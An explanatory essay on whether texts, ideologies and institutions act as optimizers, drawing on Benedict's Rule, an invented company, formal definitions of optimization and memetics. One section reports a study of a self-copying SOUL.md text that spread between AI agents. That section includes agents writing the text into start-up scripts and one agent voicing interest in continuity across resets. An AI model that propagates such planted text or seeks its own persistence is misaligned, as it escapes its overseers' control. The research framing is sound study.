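# Texts, ideologies and institutions as optimizers in AI threat models

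## What does it mean for something without a mind to carry a goal forward?

An optimizer, in the broadest sense, is anything that pushes the world toward some outcomes and away from others. Researchers in AI safety study optimizers because a powerful one aimed at the wrong outcome could do a great deal of damage. They describe these dangers in threat models, which set out who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what would stop it. The cause is usually an agent, either a person who misuses an AI system or an AI system that pursues goals of its own. But some things that cannot think, such as religious doctrines and company rules, also seem to push the world toward the same outcome for years.

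To carry a goal forward is to make the same outcome more likely after the original author or agent has gone. This doesn't require a mind, or anyone who still cares about the outcome. The definition covers cases as different as a monastic rule that has outlived its founder by nearly fifteen centuries, a company that keeps pursuing growth after its whole staff has changed, and a memory file that contains an instruction to preserve the file. In each case, it helps to ask what persists, what brings about the outcome, and whether anyone still wants it.

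### A rule and a company

The Rule of Saint Benedict, a set of instructions for running a monastery, dates from about 530. It drew on earlier compilations and came to define communal monastic life throughout the West, according to Medieval Sourcebook's *The Rule of St. Benedict*. Monks still live by it, and Saint John's Abbey, a present-day monastery, publishes the full text as *The Rule of Saint Benedict*. Several chapters cover how newcomers should learn the Rule. A newcomer has to keep knocking for four or five days before anyone lets him in. After two months as a novice, he hears the whole Rule read aloud and is told, "If you can keep it, come in. If not, feel free to leave." He hears it again six months later, and a third time four months after that. He promises obedience only after the third reading, in a document that he lays on the altar and that the monastery keeps even if he leaves.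 The abbot must follow the Rule in everything. A prior, the abbot's deputy, who shows contempt for it gets up to four warnings, then punishment, then loses his post and possibly his place in the monastery.

Benedict's Rule persists partly as a written text and partly as the monks' habits. The monks do all the work of carrying it forward, by reading the text aloud, testing newcomers and correcting one another. Benedict is long dead, but most of the men who take on his Rule have had a year to think about it and could leave if they disliked it, so the procedure tends to fill the monastery with people who want what he wanted. The exceptions included young sons whose parents handed them over, wrapping the boy's hand in the altar cloth together with the document that bound him.

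In a company, a goal can depend much less on anyone wanting it. In an invented but ordinary example, the founder wanted sales to rise by 10% every year and built that target into the bonus formula, the budget template and the criteria for promotion. Forty years later, everyone who worked with the founder has retired. The sales manager wants her bonus, and the analyst who fills in the budget template wants to go home at five. Neither needs to care about growth for its own sake for the company to keep pursuing it.

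In Levitt and March's (1988) explanation, organisations turn the lessons of their past into routines, which they define broadly to include forms, rules, strategies and technologies, as well as the beliefs and cultures around them. Routines do not depend on the particular people who carry them out, and they can survive "considerable turnover". A company that has replaced everyone goes beyond that claim, but staff rarely leave all at once, and newcomers can learn the forms from people who already know them. Levitt and March also hold that an organisation's behaviour depends on how its results compare with its aspirations, and that it responds more to whether it succeeded or failed than to the degree of success or failure. In the invented company, a missed target would therefore lead whoever worked there at the time to look for the cause.

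Shareholders may well want growth, in which case someone still holds the goal. The case becomes puzzling to the extent that the shareholders have changed too, or hold their shares through a fund and have never looked at what it owns.

### How a language model becomes an agent

The memory file takes more explaining, because its readers are AI systems.

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights, which are learned in training rather than written by hand. Developers first gather a corpus, the collection of text from which the model will learn, then clean it, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. During pretraining, the model works through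 billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does a little better. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

A freshly pretrained model can continue almost any text but is not much help to someone with a question. To make it more useful, developers post-train it. They train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs (such as those that people prefer or that a program can check as correct) and penalises others. This changes the weights again. When training stops, the product is a file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. The developer can keep the file on its own servers or publish it for anyone to download.

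A model's weights don't change in ordinary use, so any information it needs about its current task has to be supplied as text. Some of that text is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation or task. For a model on a programming team, the prompt might describe its role, tools and teammates. Developers turn the model into an agent by adding software, called scaffolding, that lets it browse the web, run programs and write files. Bengio and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can use tools and act on its surroundings to pursue goals with little or no human oversight.

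If the software running such an agent clears the conversation when a session ends, the next session starts blank. A common remedy is a memory file, which holds text that the agent saves and reads in later sessions.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built chains of agents on this pattern. They modelled the set-up on OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes OpenClaw and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Each agent had an empty notes file and a second file, SOUL.md, whose contents the software inserted into the system prompt. In one experiment, the first agent's SOUL.md contained instructions to create a small file advertising a cryptocurrency, and to save the text and pass it to the next agent. The text included the line "Your conversation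 history is gone, but this file persists." An agent that accepted the text copied it into its own SOUL.md. When the agent started its next session, it had no memory of having done so, found the text among its standing instructions, and offered it to a new agent.

In this case, only a few paragraphs on a disk persist. An agent has to pass them on, and whether it does depends largely on which model it runs and where it reads them. Agents that had saved the text in a file outside the system prompt usually failed to pass it on. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the instructions and warned the other agent about them.

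It is harder to say whether anyone wants the outcome here than it was in the monastery. The researchers wanted to learn whether the text would spread and had no interest in selling the coin. One agent, on first hearing of the scheme, wrote that the crypto angle did not interest it but that building continuity across resets did. It is debatable whether the agent was reporting a desire. Between sessions the model is not running for that agent, so the agent has nothing that could count as a desire, and if the goal exists anywhere during that time, it is in the file.

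### Four roles

An artifact can play at least four roles, and people who disagree about whether such a file "has a goal" may be thinking of different ones.

The most modest role is that of an optimized object, which an optimizer has shaped but which does no searching itself. *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* gives the standard example, which Filan credits to Abram Demski. Filan argues that a bottle's lid is just a rigid object, and that its designer was the one who wanted the water to stay in. Someone who judged only by results might conclude that the lid itself is optimizing for water in bottles, because without it the water would probably evaporate or spill. A copy of the Rule locked in a library is also an optimized object, but a less effective one, since a lid works without a reader.

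Once a text has a reader, it can set the goal of a larger system. *The ground of optimization*, an essay on what optimization is physically, describes a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, light, materials and a blueprint. If an intruder knocks out some walls at night, the crew puts them back the next day. From many different starting points, and despite interference, the chamber ends up containing the house on the blueprint. The essay calls this kind of whole an optimizing system. The blueprint does no building itself, but it is the part that sets the system's goal, because the same crew would build a different house if the blueprint were swapped for another before work began.

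The essay also uses the term "retargetability" for how easily a tiny change can redirect a system to a new target. Unlike a ball rolling into a valley, a robot that moves a vase is easy to retarget, because changing a few entries in its memory will send the vase somewhere else. This suggests a rough test for texts, which is to change only the words and see whether the outcome changes. SOUL.md should pass if the model reading it follows its instructions. The bonus formula might not, because if the company deleted it, managers who have spent their careers chasing growth could well write it back in. That would mean the goal was stored in several places in the company.

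A text can also be a replicator, which is anything that people or machines copy and whose features affect how often they copy it. Selection can then shape the text, as variants that get more copies or last longer than others become common. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran such a process deliberately. A language model wrote variants of a text, the researchers scored how well each one spread, and the best became the starting point for the next round.

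Copying may preserve something other than what the author cared about. In one chain of agents, a text promoting American dominance turned after several handovers into a note about how much the agents relied on Linux, the operating system they were running on. Agents were still passing it along, so it was a successful replicator, but it had more or less stopped carrying the original goal forward.

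It is difficult to tell whether an old text prevailed through selection or luck. Benedict's Rule was one of several monastic rules, and its last chapter recommends the rule of Basil. Benedict's may have become the standard in the West because something in the text led communities to keep it, or because of drift, the accidents of who copied what.

The remaining role is the agent, which takes in its circumstances and chooses actions in pursuit of its goals. Monks and the sales manager are agents, and so is an AI agent while it is running, at least in the engineering sense. The Rule and the memory file are not agents. Some things steer without being agents. *The ground of optimization* counts a tree as an optimizing system because the tree keeps growing upward after someone pulls off a piece of bark, though it makes no sense to ask which part of the tree is doing the optimizing. Scholars debate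 in a separate literature whether a whole company is more like the tree or the monk.

One artifact can play several of these roles, even within a day. The text in SOUL.md was produced by an optimization procedure, set an agent's goal for a session, and was then copied to the next agent.

### Why the role matters

Bengio and colleagues describe threat modelling as a structured way of mapping how AI-related risks may come about, and they report that Meta uses it to anticipate misuse of its models and that Anthropic includes it in one of its deployment standards. What a threat model includes affects what people guard. If an engineer notices one AI agent sending strange instructions to the others and shuts it down, the instructions may still be in the files of every agent that received them, but under a threat model that includes only agents, the job is finished. The instructions may also be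 elsewhere. In some runs, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents had written their slogans into a start-up script, which runs when someone opens a command line.

Other harms may have no culprit. Bengio and colleagues use the term "systemic risks" for risks that arise from how AI changes organisations and habits, rather than directly from what AI systems can do. They use "passive loss of control" for cases where people undermine their own control by relying too heavily on AI for decisions. A company whose routines reward handing more decisions to software could push towards this loss of control without any employee intending it.

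The remedies also differ. An editor can fix a blueprint, but that doesn't change the copies already in circulation. A new bonus scheme may change what a sales manager does, but it won't affect a file.

A list of everything that influences an outcome is too broad to guide anyone. *Defining optimization* discusses the worry that any system can be described, after the fact, as having optimized for exactly what it ended up doing. The essay does not consider this a serious threat to the definitions it discusses, but holds that a good definition has to resolve it. Without some limit of this kind, every form, slogan and falling rock counts as an optimizer, and a security team with one week available can't tell what to work on. The obvious reason to include the memory file is that it makes a particular outcome more likely, but so does the bottle lid.

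## Which definitions of an optimizer include a text or an institution?

A useful definition of "optimizer" should distinguish a memory file from a bottle lid. *Defining optimization* reports that no formal definition has been accepted, and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it". Several informal definitions have been proposed, most of them with minds and computer programs in view, so texts and institutions are a fairly hard test for them.

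Benedict's Rule can serve as the example of a text, and the invented company that keeps pursuing 10% growth can serve as the example of an institution. The example of an ideology can be temperance, the belief that people should give up alcohol, in an invented town where a third of the families hold it and teach it to their children.

### Counting bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from results. Suppose someone's preferences are known, so that every possible outcome has a place in a ranking from best to worst. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. A small fraction means that somebody hit a small target. A logarithm turns the fraction into bits:

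optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which the second-best of eight outcomes is worth 2 bits of optimization, because it is in the top quarter. An outcome in the top 1 in 1,024 is worth 10 bits, and each further bit halves the fraction. If some outcomes are more likely than others by default, the fraction is replaced by the probability of doing at least this well without optimization.

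Suppose a firm has a 1 in 1,024 chance of growing by 10% every year for forty years through luck alone, and the invented company did so. Its growth then counts as 10 bits of optimization. But among 1,024 such firms, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will grow this much by luck, and that is the firm people will write books about. The formula also assigns the bits to the outcome as a whole, without dividing them among the founder, the bonus scheme, the sales manager and decades of favorable conditions in the industry.

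The difficulty with the Rule is choosing a default for comparison. A community that prays together at fixed hours is extremely improbable compared with men scattered at random across a landscape, but hardly surprising compared with men who already wanted to be monks and could have followed Basil's rule instead. A reader who commented on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that finding the right default was basically "the entire problem". The reader gave the example of a taco, which is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so getting one receives a different score in each place.

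A ranking also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring how much better each outcome is than the worst one. This fails because adding a catastrophe that has no chance of happening to the set of outcomes can make the score arbitrarily low.

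Measuring optimization also depends on whose preferences are used. Any sequence of 30 coin flips could be credited with 30 bits of optimization by supposing a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore requires that stating what the mind wants and how powerful it is shorten the whole description of what happens, and that no better description be available that leaves optimization out. A coin that always lands heads doesn't need a desire for heads, because "it always lands heads" is enough. By the same standard, "temperance wants the pubs shut" has to predict more than "a third of the families think drinking is wrong".

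### Predicting by beliefs and desires

Yudkowsky borrows this requirement from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out what the thing consists of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they trust an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on springs or batteries. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that assumption may fail, and one has to return to the physical stance. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If this works "reliably and voluminously", Dennett calls the thing an intentional system and holds that it has beliefs in the fullest sense.

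Dennett applies the method even to thermostats, trees and lightning. He says a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. He advises people who live where storms come late in spring to plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has arrived. He also recalls an electrician explaining that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best. In his view, belief is still not a matter of taste, because it is an objective question whether the predictions come true.

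The company fits this definition well. An outsider who assumes that the company wants growth and that it expects its rivals to cut prices can predict much of its advertising and hiring, including how it will react to events nobody planned for. Whether this makes the company an agent in its own right is a question for the theory of group agency. The Rule on its shelf fits poorly, because the physics of ink and parchment is enough to predict everything it will do there.

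Agents often do what their standing instructions tell them, which is enough to predict that copies of the memory file, SOUL.md, will turn up. Saying that the file wants agents to copy it leads to the same prediction, but also to a false one, that the file will change its approach when an agent refuses. A file can't do that, although an agent that had adopted the text might.

Temperance is an intermediate case. Attributing the goal of closing the pub to the movement's members usually predicts as much as attributing it to temperance itself. The exception would be a doctrine that spread in a pattern none of its believers intended, the possibility that theorists of selection among ideas have in mind.

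The intentional stance has two weaknesses as a guide to danger. First, its usefulness depends on the observer. Yudkowsky notes that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need it even for humans, because it could model their brains like the moving parts of a machine. Second, critics in AI safety say that its success in familiar situations gives no reason to expect success in unprecedented ones, which are the ones they worry about. One can require a model of the system's goals to hold in new situations too, but building such a model takes some knowledge of how the system works inside.

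### Looking inside

Filan wanted a definition that someone could apply to a program's source code without running it, since one purpose of such a definition is to help people avoid running dangerous optimizers. A definition based only on effects is too broad. Under it, a system optimizes for whatever would be much lower if the system were missing or did something random. The bottle lid is one counterexample, and Filan's liver is another. Without the liver, Filan would be dead and earning nothing, and it's hard to imagine anything else the liver could do that would raise Filan's bank balance much further. Still, it seems wrong to call the liver an optimizer of income. Many parts of the invented company are like the liver in this respect. If its payroll software failed for good, sales would collapse within months, but nobody would conclude that the software had been optimizing for sales.

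In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer narrowly, as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A planning program qualifies because it compares plans, and the algorithm that trains a neural network qualifies because it searches for better weights. A bottle cap does not qualify, and in general neither does a network that classifies images, even though training has shaped it to make few errors. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish what a system is optimized *to do* from what, if anything, it optimizes *for*.

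This definition excludes the Rule and a file of weights on a disk, because neither searches for anything. The weights may qualify once a computer runs them, since training can in principle produce a network that does its own searching. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. An agent that drafts three plans and chooses the one most likely to meet a stated goal is also searching, and it does so in plain text.

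The company arguably meets the definition. At the annual budget meeting, managers compare several proposals using a template with 10% typed into a cell. The managers and the template are both parts of the company, so the search happens within the company even if it goes on in the managers' heads. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that many systems have two levels, a fast inner process that may be misguided and a slow outer test, such as bankruptcy, that constrains it. A company that sold everything below cost would score well on its own template until it went bankrupt.

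Temperance fits a search-based definition less well because the doctrine itself does not search. It gives believers an objective, and they search for ways to close pubs.

An engineer could in principle check whether a system meets the narrow definition, but whether it does is only loosely related to whether it is dangerous. Many harmless programs search, including ones that predict the shapes of proteins. Hubinger and colleagues focus on search because they expect it to produce coherent objectives, but they concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. They think a definition based only on behaviour would be no better, since even a brick reliably achieves the objective of behaving like that brick.

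### Steering without searching

Abram Demski thought that the narrow definition left out too much. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) divides optimization into two clusters. A selection process tries out options, learns how good each is, and keeps one. Examples are an engineer testing a thousand designs on a computer, and natural selection. A controller gets only one path through the world and has to steer as it goes, as a heat-seeking missile does. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection and excludes control.

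Demski illustrates the range with a series of examples. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or means of acting. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat, except that no target seems to be written down anywhere in it. A guided missile may track its target and calculate a course from fixed formulas, without comparing alternatives. A chess program chooses its moves in one real game by searching through many imagined ones. The chess program fits the narrow definition, but Demski suspects that things become agent-like earlier in the series. A controller that never searches might still be badly misaligned, though it wouldn't explicitly plan a betrayal.

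This fits the company better than the picture of a budget meeting, because somebody responds to the sales figures each month. The company would still be steering even if its managers never compared plans and only followed fixed rules such as "if sales fall, cut prices". The Rule can't sense or do anything, but the monastery that follows it can. An abbot, for example, notices that his prior has become contemptuous and warns him. An organised temperance movement also steers if its members notice a new pub and picket it. If people privately believe that drinking is wrong but never meet or act together, their belief steers only their own drinking.

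Texts also fit the scheme as options that a selection process chooses among, like the variants that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred to spread.

The distinction between selection and control is less firm than the examples suggest. Demski judges control from the outside, by how well it works, and selection largely by what happens inside the system. He therefore asks whether the two terms describe different kinds of object or just different ways of analysing the same object, and says he is somewhat confused about this.

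### Builders and a blueprint

*The ground of optimization*, an essay by Alex Flint, defines an optimizing system as a whole physical system, without trying to identify the part that does the optimizing. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite disturbances on the way.

In the example of the builders in a sealed chamber, a configuration is an arrangement of everything inside, including the builders. The basin of attraction contains every arrangement in which the crew can still work and the materials are still usable. The target set is far smaller and contains only arrangements with a house that matches the blueprint. Knocking out a few walls leaves the chamber in the basin. If an intruder scrambles the contents so thoroughly that none of the crew survives, the chamber leaves the basin and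 no house will be built.

If the chamber has the blueprint and the timber but no crew, nothing gets built, and a wall that falls down stays down. If it has the crew and the timber but no blueprint, the crew may well build something, but nobody can predict what. If all three are present and someone changes one line of the blueprint so that the front door faces south instead of north, the whole chamber moves toward a different house, and the crew will take out the north door if it is already in place. An intruder who removes a wall only delays the builders by a day, while one who edits the blueprint gets a different house, which the crew will then repair if anyone tries to change it back by hand.

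Flint describes such systems along three dimensions. Robustness is the variety and size of the disturbances the system can absorb. Duality is how cleanly it divides into an engine that optimizes and an object that is optimized. Retargetability is how easily the system can be given a new target and remain just as good at reaching it. The chamber does well on all three, with the crew as engine and the house as object. A tree is very robust, and can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down, but it does badly on duality and is harder to retarget. To give it leaves of a different shape, someone would have to change the DNA in all its cells at once.

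DNA is the closest thing in the essay to a text. Flint considers whether it might be the tree's engine, because it stays the same throughout the tree's life and tiny changes to it can disable the tree. But a strand of DNA can do nothing without the machinery of the cell, and a change to the DNA in one cell will hardly affect the tree's growth. Flint concludes that it isn't quite accurate to call DNA the engine.

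A monastery is more like the tree than the chamber. If someone changed one copy of the Rule to let newcomers be admitted immediately, the monks would probably notice, because they have heard the text many times and have other copies to compare. An AI agent with a single SOUL.md is more like the chamber. It has no memory of earlier sessions, so after an edit it may have nothing to compare the file with.

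Flint thinks that asking whether the liver is an optimizer is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. On this view, the question of whether the Rule is an optimizer has no answer, but a monastery that follows the Rule is probably an optimizing system. This is a sensible way to avoid a philosophical confusion, but it is less useful to an engineer who has to decide which file to delete.

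*Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* (2026) provides a name for the part the engineer is looking for. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith uses "scaffolded reproducers" for things, such as genes and viruses, that reproduce only by relying on machinery that is not their own. By analogy, a scaffolded agent achieves its goals only through agentic machinery that is not its own. Someone who needs a hammer barely qualifies, because people have the hands and brains to find one, whereas a virus has to drift until it reaches a cell it can infect. The essay leaves open whether such a thing should be called an agent and suggests "scaffolded optimizer" as a term that claims less. SOUL.md fits the description well, since it supplies a goal and the model supplies everything else. But the label only describes this dependence and is not evidence that the file has a goal in any richer sense than the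 blueprint does.

### Objections to Flint's definition

The temperature of a metal bar will even out from almost any starting pattern, and will do so again after someone holds a match to the bar. The bar therefore seems to be an optimizing system, as does a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Flint accepts that the ball is one, and treats the difference between it and a system containing an agent as one of degree. The ball alone can recover from a push, while a system that includes a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can also cope with a barrier. *Defining optimization* also counts such cases as optimizers, but treats agents as the more interesting class.

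One critic found this definition too permissive for thinking about AI because it ignores an agent's ability to learn to steer in unfamiliar surroundings. It therefore puts pandemics and runaway global warming in the same category as AI, though they need very different solutions. This is a strong objection to using the definition to decide what counts as AI risk, but a weaker one to using it to understand doctrines and rulebooks, which nobody thinks can learn by themselves.

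Whether a system counts as an optimizer also depends on how one describes it. Flint says that a satellite is not an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. A reader replied that drag gradually brings satellites down, so a satellite qualifies if the target is "a scorched pile of junk on the surface of the Earth". A satellite with thrusters that hold it in its orbit also qualifies, with that orbit as the target and drag as the disturbance. Another reader pointed out that one can pad any description with dummy variables that always reset to zero, which makes the basin of attraction as large as one likes and the system seem arbitrarily powerful. Requiring the simplest description would help, though observers might still disagree about which one is simplest.

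The same thing happens with institutions. A regulator that caps the company's prices can reasonably be described as an outside disturbance or as part of a larger system that keeps prices down. It is probably best to name the outcome and the system's boundary before looking at the results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards to fit.

Some optimizers also work in a single step. A program can use algebra to find the lowest point of a suitable curve, without trying a worse answer first and improving on it. Defenders of Flint's definition replied that the computer's memory starts with arbitrary contents and ends with the right answer, so there is a basin and a target. But then any program that always produces the same output would qualify, even if the output is pointless, and the definition can't explain why the solver seems to be much more of an optimizer. This objection seems to stand,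 and it matters for texts because some of them also work only once. A will carries a dead person's goal forward, but after the executor has handed over the money, nothing brings it back if an heir gives it away.

The company poses a separate problem, because a firm that tries to grow 10% every year never reaches a final target. Flint notes the same problem with a person working to make money, whose bank balance has no upper limit, and describes a continuous gradient instead of a fixed target. Several readers proposed replacing the target set with a ranking of outcomes or a numerical score. That would bring the definition closer to Yudkowsky's, while keeping Flint's requirement that the system recover from disturbances.

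### Verdicts

A text by itself is not an optimizer under any of the five approaches, and neither is a file of weights that nobody is running. The company is an optimizer under most of them. The results for temperance are mixed, largely because the word can mean either a doctrine or the people who have organised around it.

| Approach | Benedict's Rule (text) | Temperance (ideology) | The growth company (institution) |
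|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits | No score of its own; can score the monastery's results | Can score the town's sobriety, given a default | Can score its growth, but may be counting luck |
| Dennett's intentional stance | No | Doubtful, since the members' wishes usually predict as much | Yes, for much of its behaviour |
| Internal search, as Hubinger and colleagues define it | No; it is an optimized object | No; the believers do the searching | Arguably yes, when its managers compare plans |
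| Demski's control | No | Yes for an organised movement, no for the bare belief | Yes |
| Flint's optimizing system | Not alone; probably yes for a monastery that follows it | Yes for the town, if sobriety returns after a disturbance | Yes, if growth resumes after a disturbance |

### Three test questions

Someone protecting a network of AI agents can't wait for agreement on a definition of an optimizer. They can make many of their decisions by asking three questions that are more practical.

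**Does the outcome return after a disturbance?** The choice of disturbance matters, because two different goals can produce the same behaviour for years. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it might go to the doors or to whatever is red. Similarly, if the company's sales and profits have always risen together, only a year in which they diverge will show which one the managers try to restore.

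The five approaches are mostly ways of judging one system at a time, so they reveal little about what survives copying. Yet a goal that outlives its author often has to pass through many copies. Copying can preserve the words but not the outcome, or the reverse. The text about American dominance that turned into a note about Linux kept spreading after it had lost its point. An English translation of the Rule changes almost every word of the Latin, but newcomers still have to wait at the door.

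These examples differ in whether a small change would redirect them. Changing one line of the blueprint would redirect the builders. Changing one line of SOUL.md may redirect an agent, in which case that is the file to guard and check. The company may have no such line. If its goal is stored in many places that correct one another, anyone who wants a different outcome has to change most of them at about the same time.

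## Can an idea have aims that none of its believers hold?

Suppose one branch of a temperance movement expects every member to recruit two more. That branch may outgrow the others because of this rule, and in time most supporters may belong to branches that recruit, even if the branches that don't were better at keeping people sober. A member who recruits for the movement need not care whether its doctrine survives.

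The biologist Richard Dawkins described this possibility in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the book that introduced the word "meme" for an idea, phrase or practice that spreads from mind to mind. Dawkins thought biologists were too quick to assume evolution works for the good of the animal or the species, when it may work for the good of the gene. A bee that stings an attacker may die, but other bees in the hive carry the same genes. He then applied the argument to culture, suggesting that a cultural trait may have evolved as it did "simply because it is advantageous to itself" (quoted in Hofhuis and Boudry, 2019, *‘Viral’ Hunts?*).

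On this view, selection works on ideas as it does on copied texts. Any feature that leads people to pass an idea on will tend to become more common, whether or not it benefits them. A rule for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones may spread because it keeps people alive, while a chain letter may spread because its threats frighten readers.

Dennett took up the argument in the 1990s by asking *cui bono*, or who benefits. Often the people who hold an idea benefit from it, just as most of the microbes in a human body are harmless or useful. But some ideas may be more like the rabies virus, which makes dogs aggressive. The aggression harms the dog but spreads the virus through bites. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, another early supporter, wrote about groups of memes that help one another last and spread. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) gives religious doctrines and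 political ideologies as examples of these "memeplexes".

None of these writers thinks that ideas have minds. Hofhuis and Boudry, who defend the approach, say that culture has no will, and that treating it as if it had purposes is a tool for finding explanations.

### A hundred pamphlets

An equation that George Price devised for evolution in general separates two ways in which a feature can become more or less common. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, applies it to culture:

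w̄ × Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the feature, w is the number of copies that each original leaves, and a bar means an average. Δz̄ is the change in the average feature from one generation to the next. The covariance, cov(w, z), is the part of this change due to selection, and it is positive if originals with more of the feature leave more copies. The last term measures how copies differ from their originals, giving more weight to originals that leave more copies.

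Suppose a town has 100 pamphlets against drinking, and half of them end with the clause "copy me". Readers make an average of 1.5 copies of each pamphlet with the clause and 1 copy of each without it, then throw the originals away. The new generation has 75 pamphlets with the clause and 50 without, so the share with the clause has risen from 50% to 60%.

To put this into the equation, let z be 1 for a pamphlet with the clause and 0 for one without it, so that the average of z is the clause's share. The average number of copies is 1.25. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z, or 0.75 − 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Every copy is faithful, so the last term is zero. The clause's share therefore rises by 0.125 / 1.25 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

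Now suppose copyists leave out the clause 20% of the time. Of the 75 copies that should have had it, 15 don't, which leaves 60 out of 125, or 48%. Selection still adds 10 points, but omissions take away 12. In the equation, the last term is now 0.5 × 1.5 × (−0.2) = −0.15, which outweighs the 0.125. The two effects cancel when copyists omit the clause one time in six, because losing 12.5 of the 75 copies leaves it in half of the pamphlets.

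That rate applies only while half the pamphlets have the clause. As the clause becomes rarer, the pamphlets that have it compete less with each other. At a drop rate of 20%, its share therefore falls towards 40% and levels off, assuming nobody adds it to a pamphlet that lacks it. If copyists drop it more than a third of the time, it eventually disappears, because each pamphlet with the clause then leaves, on average, fewer than one copy that still has it.

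Nettle concedes that the equation is a tautology. It restates a change that has already happened and can't predict the next one. But it shows that a feature can make people much more likely to copy a text and still become less common.

Texts similar to the pamphlets spread on Facebook before the site had a "share" button, when users had to copy and paste a text to pass it on. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) traced 4,087 memes across more than 460 million posts. One began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and included a request that readers who agreed post it as their status for the rest of the day. Users made more than 470,000 exact copies of an early version. Across all versions of this meme, about 11% of copies introduced a change.

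Adamic and colleagues compared versions of the same meme with and without particular phrases. Versions that contained one of four common copying instructions, such as "copy and paste this", had on average more than 1.4 times as many copies as versions without one. Some posts dared readers to copy the text by saying that most people won't but a few admirable ones will. Versions with this dare averaged about 11 copies, compared with 7 overall. The dare appeared in 144 memes, and in 102 of them the person who added it had already used it in another meme or had a friend who had. People seem to have taken a phrase that worked in one meme and added it to another.

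This is fairly good evidence that wording can spread because of its effect on copying. The 1.4 comes from comparing the totals that different versions reached, though, so it can't simply replace the 1.5 in the pamphlet example. Chance also mattered a great deal. Most of the memes fitted a model of drift rather than selection, in which every post is equally likely to produce another copy, whatever it says.

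The health-care post's original goal also survived poorly as the post spread. It spread at first among liberals, probably as support for President Obama's health-care reform. Users then kept the sentence pattern but rewrote the post to say that no one should be without a beer because they couldn't afford one, and later, arguing for the other side, that no one should die because the government was involved with health care. On a scale from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative), people who posted the health-care version averaged −0.87, and those who posted the government version averaged 0.88.

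### Do people copy ideas at all?

Pasted text is an easy case for memetics, the study of memes, but people rarely take over a belief by copying it exactly. Someone who hears a sermon about drinking remembers the gist, fills the gaps with what he already thinks, and later repeats it in his own words. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that people mostly reconstruct ideas and that their reconstructions tend towards certain forms, which his followers call cultural attractors. If ten people hear ten different sermons and all conclude that drinking ruins families, they may agree because their minds work alike, even though none of them copied anything faithfully.

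In Price's equation, this kind of change belongs to the last term. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner picking up a style from five singers of the previous generation. In the first version, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose singers at random but forgot details and filled them in with something more predictable. In the third, singers with the most complicated songs attracted the most learners, but the learners simplified what they heard. Songs became simpler in all three versions, and the graphs look almost identical. Someone who saw only the trend would probably attribute it to selection, but selection played no part in the second version and favored complicated songs in the third.

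Experiments with people suggest that reconstruction can substantially change what is passed on, even without selection. In a transmission chain, each person hears a story or learns a set of words, then reproduces it for the next person. Everyone has exactly one successor, so selection is impossible. Yet Nettle reports that within a few rounds the product often bears little relation to the original, and that regular grammar and familiar musical rhythms appear without anyone planning them.

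Sperber's objection is a serious problem for anyone who infers from a well-made doctrine that selection must have made it good at spreading. The doctrine may suit human minds because people kept altering it. The objection has less force where people copy exact words, as with scripture, official forms and computer files.

Nettle raises the further difficulty that people influence one another in both directions. If two friends argue about drink for years and both change their minds, neither is the ancestor of the other's view, and there is no obvious way to count the copies each view has left. People may accept a simple slogan at first hearing and reject it after a long conversation, so whether it counts as successful depends on when its success is measured.

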